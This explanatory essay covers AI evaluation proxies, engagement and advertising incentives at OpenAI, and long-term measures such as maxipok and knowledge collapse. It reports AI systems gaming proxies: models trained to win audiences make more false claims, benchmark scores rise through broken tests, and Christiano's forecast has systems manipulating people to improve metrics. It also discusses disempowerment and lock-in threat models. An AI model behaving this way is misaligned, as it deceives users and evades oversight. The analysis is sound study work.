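OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of software engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict, while others were so lenient that an incomplete solution could pass.

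Scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. But broken tasks could account for at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points must have come from sound tasks. The scores were therefore good evidence that models had improved a great deal, but they couldn't reliably show which of two leading models was better.

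The last points gained on a benchmark are the least informative, as with other heavily optimized proxies, because they depend increasingly on guessing what a badly written test requires or on remembering the answer.

OpenAI also uses such evaluations to decide whether a model is safe to release. Overly strict tests can make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. Leaked answers can make it look more capable than it is, which may mislead customers. OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately for testing. These cost more, but AI has made it cheaper to find flaws in existing benchmarks.

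### Code written and software released

Companies also judge AI by how much more work people do with it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work on a task alone.

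| Measure of output | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Proposed changes sent for review | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

The gain is 180% if measured in commits, which is six times the gain in releases, and more than 1,600% if measured in lines of code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide when to release it. The economists estimate how easily more AI output can replace human effort at each stage, and find that it replaces very little. A simplified version of their model with one stage, in which code and review count equally, would be:

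- output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and review both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. An unlimited supply of code raises it only to 1.26, because the amount of review hasn't changed.

More releases don't guarantee more use. In four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, developers published more new apps overall, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. A growing share of new apps found almost no audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether these apps are poor or people need longer to discover them.

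The developers in the study chose when to adopt AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial. Demirer and colleagues checked their method by applying it to coding tools without AI and comparing one estimate with an earlier field experiment. They have little information on quality and none on software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger. Each release may also contain more improvements than before. Still, a manager who rewards commits should expect many more commits but only somewhat more software. The manager would need other evidence to know whether the software helped anyone.

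### Return visits and advertisements

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. The share of people who leave when reminded could help OpenAI judge how much use of ChatGPT is impulsive, as with the suggested breaks that Kleinberg and colleagues discuss.

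OpenAI said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It argued that its interests match its users', because people ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe for the long term. But the company earns just as much from a subscriber who returns every evening because he has stopped calling his friends.

The New York Times reported, according to the technology news site The Decoder, that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 over competitive pressure, and that OpenAI aimed to raise daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Gizmodo, citing the same report, says executives thought the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Around that time, OpenAI announced that it would loosen some of the chatbot's restrictions and allow it more "personality".

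This is consistent with the August statement, in which OpenAI said it paid attention to whether people returned daily. A person counts as a daily active user whether she stays for one minute or three hours. But Goodhart's law implies that setting a goal for a number is different from watching it. A team can meet the goal by making ChatGPT more useful, or by making it a more appealing companion for people who already talk to it too much.

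In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free and cheapest paid plans. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements won't influence answers, that the company doesn't optimize for time spent, and that it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. Advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports that more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform by the time it reached 89 countries that autumn.

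Advertising lets a company earn more when users send more messages. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however often she writes, and each answer costs the company money. Advertisers on ChatGPT can pay for views or clicks, and OpenAI advises starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. Suppose a free user clicks on one advertisement per 500 answers and the company earns $3 per click. Each answer then brings in 0.6 cents, and a user who asks ten more questions a day brings in about $22 more a year, before the cost of answering them.

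OpenAI's promise about time spent leaves this incentive in place, because a company can seek more visits and questions without trying to lengthen sessions. CIPPIC, a Canadian clinic for internet law and policy, offers a cynic's reading of the promise, in which OpenAI will optimize for retention, then purchases, then revenue per user, and protect users' experience just enough to stop them leaving. This is a prediction about motives, not evidence of what the company has done. The promise that advertisements won't affect answers does rule out one obvious abuse, which is recommending whatever an advertiser has paid for.

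### When developers compete for the same audience

Turley attributed the Code Orange to competition, and a company may feel that it can't hold back if its rivals don't. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used a simulation to test how training a model to win over an audience affects its honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people, all played by a third model, read two versions of each message and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the two models on the winning messages and, in the experiment shown below, also on the reasons the audience gave. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

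Another model then checked the messages for false claims.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
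| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not specify the material. A post about a bombing put the death toll at 80, although the reported figure was at least 78. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased.

El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in Qwen's false claims on social media, which is correct but sounds larger than a change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. In sales, Qwen made about four more misleading pitches per thousand and hardly won more contests. Llama's false claims on social media fell. When the researchers gave the simulated audience demographic profiles instead of life stories, populism and misleading sales pitches still increased, but false claims in campaign statements did not change on average.

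The simulated readers had no way to learn that a claim was false. Real customers can look things up, return a product and warn other people, as El and Zou acknowledge. The sales gains did carry over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, but they too were choosing between descriptions, not using products they had bought. The trained model was also compared with one that had no further training, so some of the change may come from further training of any kind.

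The trained models also did not face a rival that adapted to them, which is what would lock competitors into this kind of training. Suppose two sellers split a market equally, and one raises its share to 56% by training its model this way. The other loses six points and copies the method. Both presumably return to 50%, but buyers now read more false claims. Neither seller can go back alone without losing customers, though both might welcome a rule that bound them equally. Some rules of this kind already exist. When El and Zou tried to train one of OpenAI's models on election messages, the company's system blocked the attempt. OpenAI had no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

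Competition can also push a company towards quality. In early December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that this came two weeks after Google released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that Altman told staff to improve the assistant's speed, reliability and personalization, and that the company paused its advertising plans. Speed and reliability clearly benefit users. More personalization might also help them, or it might make the assistant harder to leave, and a company trying to catch up in a few weeks has little time to find out which.

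### Promises under pressure

OpenAI announced its advertising plans in mid-January and began showing advertisements in February. *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*, an article on the company's losses from the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, recalls that Altman had earlier called advertising a last resort. The change shows how little a statement of reluctance restrains a company that needs money, although Altman's statement did not rule out advertising.

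The more specific promises have lasted longer. Reuters confirmed in the autumn that the more expensive plans still had no advertisements. Keeping that promise meant giving up fairly little revenue, since only about 8.5% of weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A promise is better evidence of restraint when the company gives up more to keep it, for example by rejecting a change that would raise revenue but make people trust the assistant less.

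OpenAI's managers say they rank users' trust first, followed by value to users, value to advertisers and revenue, according to the marketing magazine Communicate. A ranking like this works as a guardrail if the company measures trust and someone has the power to stop a launch when trust falls. Otherwise the company is likely to favor revenue, which it can count every day. Communicate cites Zoë Hitzig, a former OpenAI researcher who has warned about the strength of the commercial incentives, among those who doubt that the principles will last.

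Publishing a promise gives outsiders some leverage over a company. American law forbids deceptive commercial practices, so a company that claimed not to optimize for the time users spend on its product while doing so might face legal action. But a company can usually change its policy and announce the change, and the law against deception would then offer users little help.

AI developers are under considerable financial pressure. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI's revenue rose by about half in the third quarter of 2026, to $10 billion, but it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. In November, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares the following week, and OpenAI was aiming to list in 2027.

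Investors who compare the two companies often rely on a *run rate*, which converts recent revenue into a yearly figure. Like other short-term metrics, it can mislead. A shop that multiplied its best week in December by 52, for example, would overstate its annual sales. In EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief gives the $3 billion figure for the period after Cyber Monday, a large online shopping day, compared with $2 billion before the holidays. Dir.bg reports that the run rate OpenAI gave for the whole company in October, about $50 billion, was some $20 billion below the one it had given investors a month earlier.

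A stock-market listing may make managers pay more attention to such figures, but it doesn't have to make them think less about the long term. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food franchisees, who own their branches, with managers of branches that the chain owns. Franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, before their costs, while the managers typically get no bonus for sales or profits. Franchisees can safely have strong short-term incentives because they also own the future value of the business and lose money if they let it run down.

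Shareholders own a company's future profits, so if they expect users to leave in three years, they have a reason to sell now. The fall in the share price may then prompt managers to act. Shareholders have much less financial reason to react to harms that will never drive away a customer or lead to a lawsuit, such as a student losing skills without anyone tracing the loss to her AI assistant.

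## Measures for the far future

Some choices about AI, such as a treaty on the legal rights of AI systems or a habit of leaving certain decisions to machines, might still affect people's lives in the year 2500. Anyone who wants to weigh such effects today has to use a proxy for them. An investor who predicts that a company's users will leave within three years can soon check whether she was right, but people who choose a proxy for effects in 2500 will die before the outcome shows whether it was a good one.

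### A prediction nobody can check

A company that uses a surrogate index to predict retention can check after a year which users stayed, and correct the index if it predicted badly. Bernard and colleagues could show that such indices were biased only because they had up to 20 years of data on the people in their trials.

Using early outcomes to predict late ones does not work for an outcome five centuries away, however large the sample. The result arrives long after the decisions it was supposed to guide. There is also only one world, so no comparison group lives through the same centuries without the change. And the method assumes that early and late outcomes will be related as they were in the past, but that future may contain economies and minds unlike any on record.

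Researchers could test a prediction about the far future in 20-year steps, starting with whether conditions today predict conditions 20 years from now, but the overall correlation shrinks with each added step. If the correlation across each step is 0.8 and conditions depend only on those one step earlier, the correlation over 500 years is 0.8 to the power of 25, or about 0.004. Historians can study longer spans directly, for example by asking which features of countries in 1500 were associated with prosperity in 2000, but they have few independent cases and none with advanced AI.

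A proxy for far-future welfare needs an argument for why raising it should help. Philosophers and economists have made such arguments for economic growth, a lower risk of catastrophe, and lasting changes.

### Economic growth

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen argues that societies should aim for the highest rate of growth they can sustain, within limits set by human rights. He wants a measure of wealth that counts leisure, unpaid work at home and the natural environment as well as gross domestic product (GDP).

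His main reason is that growth compounds. An economy that grows by 1% a year is 2.7 times as large after a century, while one that grows by 2% is 7.2 times as large. After two centuries the figures are 7.3 and 52. Richer societies have generally had longer lives and better schools, and wealth is useful for many purposes, including some nobody has thought of yet. That makes growth a more natural proxy for distant welfare than a measure tied to one present need.

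The GDP figures that governments publish every quarter don't show who gets the income, whether people are lonely, or how animals live. They include spending on cleaning up a polluted river but don't subtract the loss of the river. Cowen's broader measure includes some of what GDP omits, though much of what it adds is hard to measure. He also asks for sustainable growth, which requires an estimate, missing from any quarterly figure, of how likely the economy is to destroy itself.

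Economic growth can't keep compounding for more than a small fraction of the far future. After 10,000 years of growth at 2%, the economy would be about 10^86 times its present size, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If growth eventually levels off, faster growth today mainly brings the plateau forward. Reaching it ten years early is worth about ten years of the difference in welfare between life before the plateau and life on it. This benefit is large, but small compared with the value of reaching the plateau at all.

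### Lower existential risk

*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares the value of reaching a good future sooner with the value of reducing existential risk. An *existential risk* is one that threatens to end intelligent life originating on Earth, or to destroy most of its potential permanently. If civilisation would last a billion equally good years without such a catastrophe, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 10 million of those years, far more than reaching that future a decade sooner.

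In an earlier paper, *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had proposed a rule of thumb called *maxipok*, which tells people acting for the good of everyone to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The reasoning needs five premises:

1. Welfare counts equally whenever it occurs, so there is no pure time preference.
2. If civilisation survives, the future could contain vastly more good than the present.
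3. An existential catastrophe would lose almost all of that good for ever.
4. People alive now can change the probability of such a catastrophe.
5. They can't do much to change how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, accepts that the long run matters most but attacks the fifth premise. It splits the effect of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people avoid it, with *b* for doing nothing special and *x* for the action:

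- existential impact = (*P*x − *P*b) × *K*b
- trajectory impact = *P*x × (*K*x − *K*b)

In the paper's main example, terrorists can make weapons that would kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, which would make the future 5% worse at all later times. If the future without it is worth 100:

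| | No world government | World government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding extinction | 99% | 100% |
| Value if people avoid it | 100 | 95 |
| Expected value | 99 | 95 |

The existential impact is +1 and the trajectory impact is −5. Under maxipok, we should choose the world government even though it makes the expected future worse. With these figures, the government would be worth having only if the risk it removed were greater than 5%. The example makes the strong assumption that the 5% loss lasts forever, but it shows that a proxy for survival can fail in the same way as a metric for clicks.

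Maxipok would be safe to follow if almost all futures were either nearly worthless or nearly ideal. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the claim that futures divide this way *Dichotomy* and examines three defences of it.

Perhaps any decent civilisation will eventually discover what is good and act on it. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it.

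Another defence holds that value has an upper limit, and that a hundred billion free and happy people would already be close to it. Almost every surviving civilisation might then do about equally well. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims is plausibly ten times as bad. Futures could then range from near the upper limit to far below zero, and a small chance of an enormous hell might even make the expected value of survival negative.

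The best use of resources may be a thousand times better than almost any other, in which case a future that doesn't find it is comparatively worthless. The paper takes no position on whether the difference is that large. It replies that different groups may divide the available resources, and if a third of the resources go to the best use, the future has about a third of the possible value.

I think this last reply is the most damaging to maxipok, because it does not depend on any theory of value. Anyone who can shift the division slightly can improve the future without preventing a catastrophe.

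Defenders of maxipok have a partial answer. In the comments on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post that presents the critique, one reader argues that most lock-ins with predictable long-run effects would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. If so, they would already count as existential catastrophes, and following maxipok would mean trying to prevent them. Another reader points out that the paper tests its own precise version of a principle that Bostrom offered as a rule of thumb. Both points reduce the conflict in practice. But the more kinds of loss count as catastrophe, the more applying the rule depends on a full account of what makes a future good, which a proxy was supposed to make unnecessary.

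Existential risk is also hard to measure. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% a year and another at 0.1%. The first gives civilisation about a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years and the second about 99%, so ten safe years would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to record it. In practice, governments and donors would have to rely on experts' estimates. An AI company judged on those estimates could lower them by making its systems safer, or just by persuading the experts that they are safer.

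### How long an effect lasts

A third approach looks for changes that persist. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, break the value of bringing about some state of affairs into three factors:

- *significance*, the average value per year of the extra time it exists because of the action
- *persistence*, how many years it exists in total, given the action
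- *contingency*, the share of those years that would not have happened otherwise

Multiplying the three gives the value the action adds. The table shows this calculation for two invented projects. One gives pupils free tutoring for 20 years, though another charity would have started the same scheme in year 10. The other campaigns for a clause requiring countries to review an AI treaty every decade. The treaty has an 80% chance of including the clause without the campaign.

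| | Free tutoring | Review clause |
|---|---|---|
| Significance (value per year) | 100 | 5 |
| Persistence (years) | 20 | 2,000 |
| Contingency | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Total value added | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Value added in the first ten years | 1,000 | 10 |

After ten years, an evaluator would find the tutoring a hundred times better than the clause, although the clause adds twice as much overall. But the clause adds more than the tutoring only if it lasts over 1,000 years, and very few legal provisions have lasted that long. The comparison therefore depends on how long the clause lasts, which is the factor with the least evidence.

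When value and duration are both uncertain, multiplying their averages can also give the wrong expected value. Suppose a rule is equally likely to last 10 years, at a value of 1 a year, or 1,000 years, at a value of 9 a year. Multiplying the average yearly value by the average duration gives 2,525, but the true expected value is 4,505. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this error by defining significance as expected value added divided by expected time added.

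Sceptics think that the effects of nearly everything short of extinction fade over time, as those of past empires and world wars have begun to. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that advanced AI could change this. A digital system charged with enforcing a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check later versions against the original, so its goals need not drift as those of human officials do. Groups that settle distant star systems might be able to defend them indefinitely. Temporary power could then become permanent. A dictator might stay in power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and have advanced AI by the end. According to the paper, such lock-in is at least as likely this century as extinction. That judgement depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, so no one can test it beforehand.

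Persistence by itself would be a bad target. The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted for well over a century without mattering much, and a tyranny is worse the longer it lasts.

### The cluelessness argument

All these approaches assume that people can tell whether an action makes the distant future better or worse. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, asks whether they can.

Her starting case is someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays both of them, and through them many others, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a small delay almost certainly changes which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do then follows partly from the help. These effects spread over time, whereas the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared distant effects to ripples that die away on a pond.

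We can't expect the unforeseen effects of helping to cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others, the total will be about 8 units from zero on average after 100 effects, and about 80 after 10,000. Together, these effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself.

Greaves argues that this kind of ignorance about long-run effects should not affect a decision. For every story in which helping leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping does. The expected value of the unknown effects is therefore zero, and the decision can rest on the foreseeable benefit. Critics object that treating possibilities as equally likely for lack of evidence leads to contradictions. If all we know is that a book has a cover of one colour, dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red" gives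 red a probability of one half, while dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that this refutes the principle in its most general form, but not in cases where the two stories mirror each other exactly.

The reasoning fails for actions with lopsided effects. Charities that distribute malaria bednets rank highly because they save children's lives cheaply. Saving those lives also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good for the world and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't simply give them equal weight.

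Suppose saving a child gives them 60 more years of life, and the effects of a larger population are worth either +200 or −200 on the same scale. The expected net effect is positive only if the population effects have more than a 35% chance of being good. Someone who finds every probability between 25% and 60% reasonable can't say whether saving the child improves the world in the long run, although she knows exactly how much it helps the child.

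Greaves considers what someone should do when neither of two options is better on every reasonable figure. One rule therefore permits either option. A stricter rule forbids both, since each is worse on some figure. Under a third, it is indeterminate which option is permitted. Greaves thinks this last rule best captures the discomfort people feel about such choices.

Greaves is less sure how serious the problem is. She allows that a sceptic may be right to say that a rational person simply settles on a probability and acts on it. She also notes that choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most of us manage without despair. Yim, however, argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

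Near-term benefits, such as pupils learning algebra from a tutor, still have value even if the argument is right. But people with more technical skill may develop both medicines and weapons sooner, and test scores can't show which effect will matter more in 300 years. The argument gives people who care about the far future a reason to look for actions whose long-run effects they can argue for directly, such as preventing a particular catastrophe. Those arguments can be one-sided too, as the world government example shows.

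### Following good numbers to a bad place

In "You get what you measure", a section of *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how a society might go wrong while its measures improve. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a voter, but badly for helping the voter decide whom to support, because nobody can score the result. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between progress on the two kinds of goal. Companies would get better at raising profits, and police forces at lowering the number of reported crimes, until the easiest way to improve the figures was to manipulate customers or discourage complaints.

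People do notice such failures. Investigators exposed Wells Fargo, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, as people replace bad proxies and forbid the worst abuses. He thinks they will fail once the systems are too complicated for people to understand, because people will then use proxies to judge the corrections too. A country that slowed down would also fall behind its rivals.

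His account is an informal forecast, and it holds only if AI systems get better at satisfying measures faster than people get better at checking the systems. AI could also help with the checking. For example, an assistant that read every complaint to a police force might make failures harder to hide. But someone has to judge whether the assistant is doing its job, and the successes so far involve harms that investigators could recognise once they looked.

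*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and co-authors (2025), gives a different reason people might fail to change course. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI systems fill these roles more cheaply, institutions can prosper without most people and have less reason to respond to them. This could happen without a sudden takeover or a power-seeking AI system. Each employer or ministry that replaces people has a sensible local reason to do so, and growth figures would improve along the way. Losing control in one area also makes it harder for people to regain it in others, for instance when companies that no longer need workers pay for political campaigns.

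Economic growth has gone with better lives in an economy where most people earned wages and governments depended on taxing them. If neither were true, growth might no longer be a good proxy for welfare.

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the simplest version of the argument. They do little paid work but have incomes and a lot of political influence because they own property and vote. People replaced by AI could vote to tax its profits. Kulveit and co-authors would answer that such rights depend on institutions that respect them, and that pensioners live among working relatives and fellow voters whom the state still needs. People's leverage would plausibly weaken, but it is much less clear that it would weaken so far that they could no longer recover it, and the argument includes no estimate.

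### Knowledge collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a mathematical model of one such process. In the model, good decisions require two kinds of knowledge, each of which makes the other more useful. *General knowledge* is shared, such as the principles of medicine or what bonds and shares are. *Context-specific knowledge* concerns the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms or one investor's tolerance for risk.

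The mechanism works as follows:

1. Someone who works hard to understand a case learns about it and also adds a little to general knowledge. Others benefit from that addition, so she has no reason to take its full value into account.
2. AI agents give accurate advice about particular cases. People rationally put in less effort, and are better off at first.
3. With less effort, fewer additions reach the common stock, which shrinks as old knowledge goes out of date.
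4. A smaller stock makes effort less rewarding, so people cut back further.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the process to one equation:

- next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + λ × average effort

Here δ is the share of general knowledge lost each year and λ is how much effort adds to that knowledge. We can see the tipping point in an example with invented values. Both δ and λ are 0.1, *a* is the accuracy of AI advice from 0 to 1, and effort equals *x*²/(*x*² + 0.04), where *x* is the stock of general knowledge times (1 − *a*).

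| Accuracy of AI advice | Stable stock of knowledge | Stock below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Above 0.60 | None | Always collapses |

As advice becomes more accurate, the stable level of the stock falls gradually at first and then disappears. If accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the stock falls from 0.80 to 0.78 in the first year, to 0.62 after 10 years and to 0.47 after 20. Returning to the old accuracy within about 40 years would reverse the decline. After that, the stock is below 0.20 and would keep falling even at the old accuracy.

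In the full model, too, more accurate advice can raise welfare up to a point and then lower it. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider making advice deliberately less precise. The MIT Stone Center, which circulated their paper, describes in its summary a temporary moratorium on AI agents to rebuild knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. The order matters because, in the table's example, a knowledge stock of 0.19 will recover without AI, as it is far above the tipping point of 0.04. Once the stock has passed 0.20, advice with an accuracy of 0.5 is safe again.

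Collapse depends on people sharply cutting their effort when advice improves, so it may not happen if professional rules or curiosity keep them learning. The result also assumes that AI can't fully replace people as a source of general knowledge. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some new knowledge by itself, the stock of knowledge stays above zero even in the bad outcome. They cite AI's help in designing proteins, so how much AI can contribute is still unsettled.

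Kallel and El Louadi object that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds, although the conclusion depends on it. The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable platforms in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working problems out together, or they may be doing it in private chats and company documents. They may also spend the time they save on harder problems and publish the solutions. Kallel and El Louadi say the central mechanism would fail if people did this systematically. Robbins adds in a blog post, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, that the model has no overlapping generations, and argues that including them would change its results on stability.

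People could also notice the decline, since public questions and articles are easy to count. In the invented example, they would have decades to act. But a cap on the quality of advice would require users to accept worse advice for the sake of knowledge that mostly benefits others, and Kallel and El Louadi think it is politically infeasible. Better pooling of what people learn is a more attractive remedy, since in the model it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. For example, a hospital could pay doctors to write up difficult cases.

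### Keeping options open

If no measure of the far future can be checked, it makes sense to avoid irreversible decisions. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests ways to postpone them, such as clauses that make major treaties expire unless countries renew them, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and agreements to slow the development of the most capable AI. It also recommends preventing any single country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AI, and doing more moral reflection before anything becomes permanent.

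Scheduling a review can raise the expected value of a rule that would otherwise be permanent. Suppose a permanent rule has a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth −50, for an expected value of 40. If people review the rule after 20 years, keep it if it is good, and repeal it if it is bad, when it has done only 5 in harm, the expected value rises to 58. People might also repeal a good rule by mistake, after it has produced only 5 of its 100. The review is still worth having if the chance of a good rule being repealed this way is below about 32%.

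Delaying a decision deprives people who would have benefited from it, and a danger may grow in the meantime. Keeping options open can conflict with survival, since a world that refuses a strong government stays free but also remains exposed to terrorists. Keeping options open also preserves them for people with bad aims. The ability to correct errors helps only if the people doing the correcting can still recognise them. A generation that has come to care about the measured version of a good life, as Nguyen's travellers came to care about their step counts, might review every treaty and fail to notice the errors.

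Once someone scores how well the advice is followed, the score becomes a proxy. A government praised for the number of its review clauses can add one to every law, then renew each law without reading it. A count of available options would rank a hundred similar AI assistants above three that differ in important ways. In Neth's terms, the seriousness of a review is an omitted feature, and officials under pressure would have reason to neglect it.

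The ability to correct errors, unlike distant welfare, leaves evidence within a few years. An auditor could plant known mistakes in a benefits system and record how many the agency finds, or measure how long the agency takes to end a harmful practice after the first good evidence of harm. An agency judged on these figures might fix trivial errors quickly or be slow to admit that the evidence was good, so auditors would have to keep changing the tests. They still couldn't test the hardest case, a mistake that leaves people without the power to correct it.
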